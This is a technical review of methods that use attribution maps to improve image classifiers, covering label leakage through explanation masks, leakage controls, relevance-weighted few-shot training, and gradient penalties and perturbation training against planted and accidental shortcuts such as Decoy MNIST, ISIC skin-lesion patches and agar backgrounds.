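Puli and colleagues also use an example with three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label matches $a$ 90% of the time if $c$ is 1, and $b$ 90% of the time if $c$ is 0. An explanation that shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second, but never $c$, allows 90% accuracy. The value of $a$ alone would allow only 70%. The other 20 points come from knowing which coin the explanation shows. An explanation that always shows the same inputs can't encode anything through its selection.

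This definition covers explanations computed from the input alone, and Puli and colleagues leave those that also use the true label to future work. The masked photographs belong to the second group, which Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) address in *Don't be fooled*. They prove that a subset of features chosen with the true label can predict the label better than all the features together, because the selection can leave out features that count against that label. In their example, a hospital note reads "pt denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" could make a patient with a 55% chance of readmission appear to have an 80% chance.

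They also prove that this can't happen on average if the selection depends only on the input. Such a mask adds no information to the image, but it can still help an imperfect model use the image better. The baseline of 66.3% on STL10 leaves plenty of room for such an improvement, but the 2023 results don't show how much of the gain came from it.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath also found this effect in practice when they tested seven common attribution methods, including integrated gradients, on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. When the maps explained the true label, many of the methods gave better predictions from a subset of the features than from all of them, on all three datasets. Part of this improvement could come from errors in the model that made the predictions, but methods that did not use the label showed a much smaller improvement, which suggests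 that leakage is the main cause.

### Controls for leakage

The most direct control is to change the class that the mask explains. Masks for the predicted class can be computed for any new image. If accuracy then falls back to the baseline, the gain came from the label. Masks for a randomly chosen wrong class would reveal more, because if the classifier then outputs that class, the mask is determining the output, as in the linear example. A third control is to train a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did. The 2023 study reports none of these controls.

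Filling the removed pixels less conspicuously also helps. In their ROAD test, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the outline of the mask is hard to recover. This made removal tests much more consistent. With a fixed fill value, the rankings of eight attribution methods under the "most relevant first" and "least relevant first" tests had a correlation of −0.01, compared with 0.61 with the new fill. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD for the same reason.

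In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that one method, which trains a feature selector and a classifier together, recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel, whose position served as a code for the digit. They proposed another safeguard, EVAL-X, which judges selections with a separate model trained on randomly masked inputs. Because random masks are unrelated to the label, that model cannot learn such a code.

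EVAL-X would not have been enough for the photographs, though. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath used such an evaluator and still found leakage with the true label, because removing contrary evidence skews the predictions even of a model that can't decode the selection. Puli and colleagues found a problem even for explanations that don't use the label. An encoding explanation never gets the best possible EVAL-X score, but some score higher than non-encoding ones. Their own score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty for the dependence in their definition of encoding. ROAR, an older test that removes the highlighted inputs and retrains, gives its best possible score to the coin explanation that hides $c$.

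Even if a gain remained under these controls, it would not show that the models generalise better to new distributions. The 2023 study took its training and test images from the same collections, with the same classes, so it involved no distribution shift.

### Predicting the explanation from the image

Apicella and colleagues concluded that a usable system would have to approximate the correct-class map for new images. *Towards a general framework for improving the performance of classifiers using XAI* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2024) outlines such a system. It leaves an existing classifier $M$ unchanged and adds a module $F$, which predicts a compressed attribution map for the true class from the image. A small extra classifier then combines this prediction with the output of $M$. One advantage is that the large model needs no retraining.

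The paper proposes two ways to train it. In the first, an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it) compresses the training images' maps into codes. $F$ learns to predict these codes from the images, and the small classifier learns from the codes together with the output of $M$. In the second, a single network learns to produce the map directly from the image. The small classifier takes this network's internal values as input and is trained at the same time. Neither version has been tested experimentally.

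If the training maps explain the true class, their codes may reveal the label. The first version's small classifier learns from these codes but gets only the predictions of $F$ on new images, so it could learn to depend on a signal that is much less reliable in use. The second version avoids this mismatch because its codes come from the image in both training and use.

If the correct class can be inferred from a map, predicting that map accurately is at least as hard as classifying the image. $F$ is in effect a second network with the same input image, so a fair test would compare the system with $M$ plus a second network of similar size trained on ordinary labels.

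### Relevance weights during few-shot training

Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) had already found a way to use attribution without labels for the test images, and they tested it under distribution shift in *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*. In few-shot classification, a model has to recognise new classes from a handful of examples. In a "5-way 1-shot" task, the model gets one labelled image for each of five classes and has to sort further images into those classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Training consists of many such tasks, called episodes, with different classes each time.

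Each training episode has four steps:

1. The model makes its prediction $p$ in the usual way.
2. LRP gives a relevance $R$ to each of the features $f$ that enter the final classifier. Dividing by the largest absolute value puts $R$ between −1 and 1.
3. The method multiplies each feature by $1 + R$.
4. The classifier makes a second prediction $p'$ from the reweighted features, and training minimises $\xi L(y,p) + \lambda L(y,p')$, where $L$ is the usual classification loss and $\xi$ and $\lambda$ set the balance.

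If three features have relevance 4, −2 and 0, their normalised relevance is 1, −0.5 and 0, and the method multiplies them by 2, 0.5 and 1. The method doesn't require choosing which features to delete, although it does multiply a feature by zero if its normalised relevance is −1.

One of the three models they tested classifies by cosine similarity, which gives every class a positive score, so the maps for different classes look similar. For that model, they start the propagation from $\ln\big(P(K-1)/(1-P)\big)$, where $P$ is the probability of the class and $K$ is the number of classes. This value is positive only if $P$ is greater than $1/K$, the probability under random guessing. With five classes, a probability of 0.5 gives 1.39 and a probability of 0.1 gives −0.81.

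The balance between the two losses matters because attribution maps of an untrained classifier mean little. The cosine model has no classifier weights to learn, and it trained well on the reweighted prediction alone. The other two models learn their final classifier, and were hard to train on the reweighted prediction alone, with only marginal gains. Sun and colleagues kept the ordinary loss for those two and gave it more influence in the 1-shot setting.

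Sun and colleagues argue that amplifying the features a model already relies on counteracts overfitting when the model is wrong, because the features behind the wrong answer become larger and the loss penalises them more. For example, if there are two classes and reweighting doubles the winning class's lead from 1 to 2, the loss rises from 1.31 to 2.13 when the winner is wrong and falls from 0.31 to 0.13 when it is right. Mistakes then have more influence on training relative to correct answers. Although the weights favour relevant features, training can end up suppressing those features when the model's prediction disagrees with the training label.

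The models were trained on miniImagenet, a collection of general photographs, and tested on four other datasets: birds (CUB), cars, places and plants (Plantae). The gains were largest for the cosine model, a cross attention network, in the 5-shot setting.

| Test collection | Cross attention network, ordinary | With relevance weights | RelationNet, ordinary | With relevance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
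| miniImagenet (source) | 79.6% | 80.9% | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| Birds | 63.1% | 66.6% | 58.8% | 59.3% |
| Cars | 41.5% | 43.9% | 38.9% | 39.2% |
| Places | 72.9% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Plants | 50.5% | 53.3% | 47.4% | 48.1% |

In the 1-shot setting, the cross attention network gained between 0.1 and 1.7 points on the four new collections. RelationNet, which learns how to compare images, gained up to 1.3 points but lost 0.3 on places. The third model, a graph neural network, gained between 0.1 and 1.8 points. These gains are small compared with the gap between collections. The cross attention network scored 38 points lower on cars than on miniImagenet, and relevance weights raised its cars score by 2.4 points.

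It is also unclear how far the gains are specific to distribution shift. The cross attention network improved more on the new collections than on miniImagenet in the 5-shot setting, as one would hope, but RelationNet improved more on miniImagenet than on any of the new collections. The miniImagenet test also uses new classes, though, so a method that helps with unfamiliar classes would help there too.

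That fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that a classifier trained on fixed classes discards whatever those classes don't require. A classifier of cat breeds, for example, learns about eyes and tails but ignores sofas, which a later task might need. They found that relevance weights spread the image features more evenly over the network's channels on all four new collections. The model needs to keep a wider range of features. Unlike avoiding a shortcut, this doesn't require anyone to know which features are stable.

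The closest thing to a control is a comparison with an existing method that randomly perturbs features inside the network during training, which also discourages reliance on a few of them. In separate 1-shot experiments with RelationNet, accuracy with relevance weights was 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than with noise from a fixed distribution on birds, places and plants, and 0.1 points lower on cars. Differences this small may not be reliable, because the published margins of error, around 0.3 to 0.5 points, reflect variation between test episodes and not between training runs. A version that learns the noise distribution from additional collections did better on birds, and combining it with relevance weights raised accuracy on all four collections, by 2.1 points on places, 1.0 on plants and 0.4 on the other two.

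## Handwritten digits with a planted shortcut

Relevance weights use a model's own attribution maps to choose which features to strengthen. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross and colleagues instead have a person mark the parts of each input that the gradient penalty should suppress. Earlier researchers had used human annotations similarly for support vector machines and certain text classifiers, but this method works for any differentiable model, including neural networks. Ross and colleagues tested it mainly on data in which they had planted the misleading rule, so they knew what a corrected model should ignore.

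### The gradient penalty

The annotator's marks form a matrix $A$, with a row for each training example and a column for each input feature. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant to the prediction for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

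The first term is the usual classification loss. Here $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The middle term, the gradient penalty, sums the squared input gradients of the marked features. Unmarked features add nothing because their entries in $A$ are zero. The last term is a standard penalty on large values of the model's parameters $\theta$.

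The penalty uses the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over all classes, rather than the gradient of the predicted probability. Ross and colleagues chose the logarithm because it performed best, and a two-class case suggests why. Suppose a marked feature contributes to the log-odds with weight $b$, and the model gives one class probability $p$. The gradient of $p$ is $b\,p(1-p)$, which is only about $0.01b$ when $p = 0.99$, so a confident model could rely heavily on the marked feature and incur almost no penalty. The gradient of the summed logarithms is $b(1-2p)$, and its size at $p = 0.99$ is $0.98b$. In their conference slides, Ross and colleagues interpret the sum as a distance from total uncertainty, so the penalty falls on marked features that make the model more or less certain.

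Speed was one reason to use input gradients. LIME, an alternative, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one image, compared with 0.000045 seconds for a gradient. At those rates, explaining 60,000 training images would take more than 25 hours with LIME and under three seconds with gradients. The explanations also change throughout training, so they have to be recomputed.

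An annotator could also mark the relevant features and have training enlarge their gradients. Ross and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. First, even a relevant feature should have a small gradient when the input is far from the boundary between classes, because small changes to such an input should not affect the prediction. Second, no one knows in advance how large a relevant feature's gradient should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is zero.

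The penalty is soft, so it discourages the model from using marked features but does not remove them. The model can still use a marked feature if doing so reduces the classification loss enough. This matters because people's marks can be imprecise, and deleting everything they mark could destroy useful information. The marks can also differ between examples, which matters when a feature is irrelevant only in some contexts. Any example without annotations has a row of zeros.

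The strength $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. Researchers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out validation data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, a model that uses it will score well. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal, which gave $\lambda_1 = 1000$ in most of their experiments. Changing this value by a factor of ten made little difference to accuracy, but with a much larger value the penalty outweighed the classification loss and the model's predictions were no better than chance.

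### Grey squares, flowers and coloured corners

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons reached 96% accuracy on the MNIST test images. Ross and colleagues built Decoy MNIST by adding a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a 0 has a white square (255) and a 9 has a dark one (30). In the test images, the shade is random.

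The same network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images of Decoy MNIST but only 55% on the test images. Attribution maps showed that it was relying on the planted squares. In one example, it misread a 7 as a 3, and both gradients and LIME attributed the prediction to the square. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares in $A$ and trained with the penalty, test accuracy rose to 96%, the same as the network reached on ordinary MNIST.

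Other groups have repeated the test with different networks. Rieger, Singh and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with their own method in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019). Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues also added squares to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022).

| Test accuracy | No squares | Squares, ordinary training | Squares, gradient penalty |
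|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Ross and colleagues | 96% | 55% | 96% |
| Digits, Rieger and colleagues | – | 60.1% | 99.0% |
| Digits, Friedrich and colleagues | 98.8% | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| Clothing, Friedrich and colleagues | 89.1% | 58.3% | 89.4% |

Friedrich and colleagues found that the penalty can also repair a network that has already learned the shortcut. They trained a network for 50 epochs (passes through the data) without the penalty and then turned the penalty on. Accuracy dropped sharply at first and then recovered.

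The results also support penalising irrelevant features. HINT, which instead rewards a model for using relevant features, reached 96.6% on the digits but only 58.2% on the clothing, no better than ordinary training. A model rewarded for using the garment can still use the square as well. However, HINT gained 21 points on the clothing when the masks were incomplete, so its failure with correct masks may be due more to unstable training than to the principle of rewarding relevance.

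For their Iris-Cancer test, Ross and colleagues built a table of 100 rows. They took 50 flowers from each of two species and 50 patients from each of two breast-tumour classes, and joined each flower's four measurements to a patient's 30. Either set of measurements can be used to predict the class. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits of the data was 92%, and it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test rows. After training with a penalty on those measurements, accuracy was almost exactly the same with and without them. The penalty worked, but deleting the four flower columns before training would have guaranteed that the model didn't depend on them.

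The third dataset consists of 5 by 5 pixel images in four colours, with two rules that each distinguish the two classes. In class 1, the four corner pixels share one colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, neither is true. Both rules also hold in the test images, so neither is a shortcut, and the experiment tests only whether annotation can change which rule a network learns.

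Without annotation, the network learned the corner rule every time. Penalising the corners made it learn the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. With fewer annotations or a weaker penalty, it often learned a mixture of both. However, 50 annotated images were enough if every training batch included some of them. Each batch held 256 images, so if the 50 had been scattered at random among roughly 20,000, about half the batches would have had no annotated images and therefore no penalty.

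Good annotations also reduced the amount of training data needed. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without annotation. Marking only the corners steered the network towards the top-row rule and lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The researchers suggest that this rule is harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

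### Finding another explanation

Annotation takes time, and sometimes nobody knows which features are the wrong ones. For these cases Ross and colleagues proposed the cycle of marking and retraining described earlier, which they call find-another-explanation. It begins with an empty matrix, $A_0 = 0$, and trains a model $\theta_0$ in the ordinary way. Each further round computes

$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c\big[f_X \mid \theta_t\big], \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, X, y, A_{t+1}).$$

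Here $f_X \mid \theta_t$ stands for the latest model's input gradients on the whole training set, and $M_c$ marks each feature whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest. The next model trains with a penalty on all features marked in this or earlier rounds. For example, if the gradients are 9, 7, 5 and 1 and the cutoff is $c = 0.67$, the threshold is about 6, so $M_c$ marks the first two features. In the experiments, this cutoff usually marked 2% to 5% of features.

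On the coloured images, the initial network learns the corner rule, so its largest gradients are at the corners and the procedure marks those pixels. The next network, trained with $\lambda_1 = 1000$, switches to the top-row rule and is still accurate. The procedure then marks the top-row pixels as well. For the last network, Ross and colleagues raised $\lambda_1$ to a million. Its accuracy was no better than guessing and its gradient maps were mostly noise. They warn that accuracy may be misleading under such a strong penalty, and give more weight to the maps having stopped changing as a sign that the network had no rules left to learn.

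The procedure also worked on the two datasets with misleading features. On Decoy MNIST, one round of marking and retraining restored accuracy to the level reached on ordinary MNIST. More rounds did not always help, because the last networks sometimes went back to using the squares. On Iris-Cancer, the initial model relied heavily on the flower measurements, and later models did worse on the training data but better on the test data.

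Someone still has to choose among the models, and accuracy on the source data is a poor guide because the model that uses the shortcut tends to score highest. An expert can instead look at the maps and easily reject one that highlights a grey square in the corner, which takes much less work than marking thousands of images. Ross and colleagues also tried the procedure on messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and the other about Christianity, but there the explanations gave the expert less basis for choosing. The most influential words changed from round to round but mostly remained plausible, while test accuracy was unstable. Some domain generalisation methods also suppress a model's strongest features, but they do so automatically, without an expert choosing the result.

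The earlier example with a stable feature S and a shortcut B shows when the procedure can separate the two. S had a weight of 1.39 and B had a weight of 2.94, so their ratio was 0.47. Because this is below the cutoff of 0.67, the procedure marks only B, and a strong enough penalty then produces a model that relies on S. If S agreed with the label 90% of the time, its weight would be 2.20 and the ratio 0.75. The procedure would then mark both features, leaving the next model no feature it could use without a penalty.

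Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes the same failure with two classes of points in opposite quadrants of a plane. Either coordinate separates the classes perfectly, but a network usually draws a diagonal boundary that depends on both, and the marks fill up after one round. His remedy is to train the models at the same time and penalise similarity between their gradients:

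$$\sum_a \mathcal{L}(\theta_a) + \sum_{a<b}\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_a, \nabla_x f_b\big).$$

The cosine is zero when two gradients are perpendicular. With this loss, one model learned a vertical boundary and the other a horizontal one.

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, applied the remedy to data with eight features and four valid rules, each using its own two features. Ordinary training blended the rules. Logistic regression, for instance, was 99% accurate in training but only 49% to 75% accurate on tests where just one rule held. Training four networks together recovered the separate rules closely. However, the user has to choose the number of models. Raw images are also a problem because two models can have perpendicular gradients just by using alternate pixels of the same object, so the researchers first compressed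 their images into a few numbers.

### Why the grey square is easy to correct

Decoy MNIST suits the gradient penalty unusually well. Ross and colleagues planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew exactly what it was. It is always in one of the four corners, it does not overlap the digit, and a program can mark its 16 pixels without error. Just rearranging the image makes the task harder, as in a later version from *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), where the digit and the decoy randomly swap places.

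Whether the shortcut overlaps the digit matters most. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test images. An ordinary network classified 0.2% of the test images correctly, and so did one trained with the gradient penalty. The colour is in the strokes of the digit, so any mask that covers it also covers the shape. Their own method, CDEP, penalises the relevance of single pixels, which can show colour but not shape, and does not penalise groups of pixels. It reached 31.0% accuracy, still far below the 97.2% it achieved on Decoy MNIST.

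When the shortcut can be marked separately, the annotations need not be numerous or complete. Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen masks were enough for the gradient penalty to counteract the squares. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a variant with squares in all four corners, which lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. Annotating 189 images, or 0.4% of the training set, restored accuracy to within 1.7 percentage points of the original.

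Friedrich and colleagues also varied the quality of the masks on the digits, a useful control because penalising gradients everywhere can improve generalisation by itself. The gradient penalty raised accuracy by 19.9 points with correct masks, 19.6 with incomplete ones and only 3.3 with arbitrary ones, so most of the gain depended on marking the right place. CDEP gained 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, which suggests that its improvement had little to do with what the annotator marked.

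The correction may not need attribution maps at all. Friedrich and colleagues also tested using the masks to add training images with the square removed, and this method reached 98.9%, level with the gradient penalty. The penalty had an advantage when annotation was scarce or incomplete. With incomplete masks, the added images still contained part of the square, and this method's gain fell from 20 points to 6.7.

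The maps also did not reliably show whether the correction had worked. Friedrich and colleagues scored how strongly each kind of map highlighted the square. After training with the penalty, the score fell from 23.1% to zero for input gradients, which the penalty directly suppresses, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Accuracy on images with random squares, which is better evidence, had recovered completely.

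In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found much smaller benefits on a less tidy version of the task. They placed clothing from Fashion-MNIST on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background matched to the garment, or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut agreed with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They tested one loss that penalises gradients outside the garment, much like the original penalty, and another that aligns the whole map with the garment's outline.

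These two losses raised the share of relevance that fell on the garment by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the model on additional copies that showed only the garment raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gains were clearest for the corner square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, and smaller for the colour cast, which stays on the garment when the background is removed. Dembinsky and colleagues had even chosen each penalty's strength by accuracy on test images with random shortcuts. This should favour the methods, and it is impossible when the target distribution is unknown.

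The averages include weak shortcuts that did little damage, so they understate how much a penalty can help in a case as extreme as Decoy MNIST. The masks also covered the entire background instead of 16 known pixels, which gave the penalty far more to suppress. Even so, the same annotations improved accuracy more when Dembinsky and colleagues used them to change the training images than when they used them to change the maps.

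## Skin lesions and plant leaves with known shortcuts

Two collections of real images, one of skin lesions and one of sugar beet leaves, contain accidental shortcuts similar to the planted grey squares. Researchers often use these collections to test penalties on attribution maps because people can name the shortcuts and mark where they are.

### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes images of skin lesions with their diagnoses. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 of them, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. About half of the benign images contain a colourful patch, and none of the malignant ones do. A network can classify every image with a patch as benign without error, but it then tends to mistake benign lesions without a patch for cancer.

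Their method, CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalisation), measures the contribution of a whole group of pixels. It carries two quantities through the network, β for what comes from the group and γ for everything else. At the end they add up to the class scores, $g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$. In a linear layer the split is simple. If a neuron computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$, the group contains only $x_1$, and the inputs are 4 and 1, then β is 8 and γ is 3. Other kinds of layer need a rule for dividing their output. Training minimises

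$$-\sum_{i}\log f(x_i)_{y_i} \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i}\sum_{S}\big\|\beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S}\big\|_1,$$

where the first term is the usual classification loss and $t_{i,S}$ is the contribution that the user wants group $S$ to make in image $i$. For a patch, the target is zero.

The gradient penalty has to differentiate a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP computes β on the forward pass and can leave the early layers of a pretrained network frozen. However, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that CDEP scores the group as a whole rather than its individual pixels. It also needs a custom rule for each type of layer, which may rule out some architectures.

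A program made the masks by dividing each image into regions of similar colour and marking those that differed substantially from what Rieger and colleagues call typical Caucasian skin tone. This rule could also mark healthy skin in images of people with darker skin.

They fine-tuned VGG16, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and reported the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers found with the share of cancer predictions that are correct.

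| Training | F1, test images without patches | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Leaving out the images with patches gave more than half of CDEP's improvement without any attribution. Little useful data was lost because the patches occur only in the benign class, which has images to spare. This approach would be impossible if every benign image had a patch. The gradient penalty's poor result is weak evidence against it, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate, and prevented a wider search for good settings.

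### Sugar beet leaves on agar

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some healthy and some that they had infected with Cercospora leaf spot. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient gel. They took ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel, including some outside the visible range.

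A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes), although only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network used the leaf tissue to identify healthy leaves but the agar to identify infected ones, even when spots were visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from the agar under healthy leaves.

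Their remedy, explanatory interactive learning, repeats four steps:

1. The model picks an example and shows a person its prediction and attribution map.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the person gives the correct label. If it is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant parts.
3. The method turns the marks into a mask for the gradient penalty or into counterexamples, which are copies of the input with the marked parts randomised or replaced and the label unchanged.
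4. The model retrains on the enlarged data.

Counterexamples work with any model, even one that has no gradients. If a linear model scores an input as $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2$, and two copies of the input that differ only in the irrelevant feature $\phi_2$ must get the same score, then $w_2$ has to be zero. On clothing pictures with decoy squares, one counterexample per training image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%. Three per image raised it to 85%, the same as with the gradient penalty.

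A biologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers then simulated her corrections with masks of the leaf tissue, instead of having an expert correct the plant images one at a time. They applied the gradient penalty to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM takes its gradients.

| Balanced accuracy | Ordinary training | With corrections |
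|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Colour, original background | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The small losses on the original images are expected, because the agar still helps predict the label there. With the background replaced, the gain in accuracy was 6 or 32 points, depending on the replacement. A single figure for accuracy without the shortcut therefore means little unless the replacement is also reported.

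None of the settings that Schramowski and colleagues tried made the network trained on colour images ignore the background completely. They explain that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which the colour images did not include. A penalty on a shortcut works better when the remaining features are informative enough to replace it.

### Flat at the training points, steep in between

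The gradient penalty checks the model only at the training examples. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla, Wicker and Weller (2023) argue that this leaves a gap. A simple function shows the problem. Suppose a shortcut $x_2$ takes only whole-number values in the training data, and the model computes

$$f(x_2) = x_2 - \frac{\sin(2\pi x_2)}{2\pi}, \qquad f'(x_2) = 1 - \cos(2\pi x_2).$$

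The function is a staircase, and the penalty measures its gradient only at whole numbers, where the steps are flat. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the output rises by 1 each time $x_2$ does.

A smoother function can change less between points where it is flat. If the second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size, a function that is flat at two points one unit apart can change by at most $M/4$ between them. The staircase has $M = 2\pi$, so it can change by up to 1.57. With $M = 0.4$, the limit would be 0.1.

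Theorem 1 makes the argument for regression with two inputs, of which $x_2$ is irrelevant. Heo and colleagues infer $f$ with a Gaussian process, a method that starts from a probability distribution over functions, and require $\partial f/\partial x_2 = 0$ at every training point. Two parameters of the starting distribution, α and β, set the smoothness. The smaller their ratio $\alpha/\beta$, the more slowly the function tends to vary. If $x_2$ moves by δ, then

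$$f(x + [0,\delta]) - f(x) \;\ge\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where Θ gives the rate of growth and omits constants. The output still changes when the irrelevant input does, and the bound shrinks only if $\alpha/\beta$ does. The proof uses approximations along the way, so the formula is a better guide to what the change depends on than to its size. A companion result for two-layer networks has the possible change growing with the squared size of the weights.

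Making the model smooth in $x_2$ alone would solve the problem, but smoothness can't be controlled for a single feature in a neural network. The usual tool, weight decay, penalises large parameters and so also dampens the response to stable features.

Heo and colleagues therefore change the marked pixels during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + a\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon\odot m_n), y_n\big) \Big\}.$$

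The mask $m_n$ is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, ε changes each marked pixel by at most κ, and $a$ sets the weight of the second term. The maximum corresponds to the most damaging change. In the staircase example, this would test the model at values such as 0.5 and 1, where its output differs.

Theorem 2 bounds the result from above:

$$|f(x + [0,\delta]) - f(x)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

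Over the possible inputs, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in $x_2$ and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ is the greatest distance along $x_2$ from any possible input to the nearest input on which the trained model has a low loss. If the perturbations cover every value of $x_2$, $C$ is zero and the model ignores $x_2$, whatever the value of $\alpha/\beta$.

Covering every value gets much harder when there are many irrelevant features, as Proposition 1 shows for random perturbations. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the label $y$ exactly, and one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear model then gives the relevant feature the weight

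$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{each}.$$

With $K = 10$, the relevant feature's weight is 0.91 if there is one irrelevant feature, 0.5 if there are ten, and 0.01 if there are a thousand. The weight falls because the model can average the irrelevant features, which cancels out their independent noise. An image background easily contains thousands of pixels.

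A gradient penalty does not have this weakness, since it acts on each marked pixel directly. Heo and colleagues therefore propose using both.

### Worst-group accuracy on three datasets

They compared three ways of choosing the perturbation. The first adds random noise. The second, projected gradient descent, searches for the change that raises the loss most but may not find it. The third, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network to get a guaranteed limit on how much the loss can rise, but it scales poorly to large networks.

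The tests used the skin lesions, the leaves and the harder version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy fills half the image and swaps sides. All figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Skin lesions | Plant leaves | Harder decoy digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 54.8% | 10.5% |
| GroupDRO (group labels, no masks) | 58.5% | 58.0% | 28.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 60.2% | 68.2% | 46.2% |
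| CDEP | 60.9% | 54.2% | 10.0% |
| Random noise | 55.2% | 64.5% | 19.5% |
| Gradient search | 64.4% | 78.5% | 51.4% |
| Interval bounds | 64.2% | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| Gradient search and penalty | 67.5% | 76.7% | 95.8% |
| Interval bounds and penalty | 65.2% | 80.1% | 95.0% |

The benefit of combining the two approaches is clearest on the digits, and gradient measurements help explain it. The penalty alone made the network almost insensitive to the decoy, but also reduced its sensitivity to the digit. Training with interval bounds alone kept the network much more sensitive to the digit than to the decoy, but left it considerably sensitive to the decoy. With both methods, the network was more sensitive to the digit than with the penalty alone, and less sensitive to the decoy than with interval bounds alone.

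The combination needs suitable settings. Limiting perturbations to 0.1 instead of 3 lowered worst-group accuracy on the digits from 95.8% to 30.0%. Heo and colleagues chose settings on validation images whose decoys no longer matched the digit, which favours the methods. Training with the penalty and gradient search took seven times as long as ordinary training, and training with the penalty and interval bounds took 3.5 times as long.

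Combining objectives does not always preserve the benefits of each. Dembinsky and colleagues combined their four losses on clothing pictures. This improved results in some of the corner-square settings but did not reliably keep the best effects of the separate losses.

CDEP's results here look much worse than in Rieger and colleagues' own tests, but the set-ups differ. Rieger and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network and measured F1, whereas Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and measured worst-group accuracy. CDEP and the gradient penalty had both done well on the original decoy digits, so Heo and colleagues made the task harder. CDEP's result for the leaves is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 24.7 points across runs.

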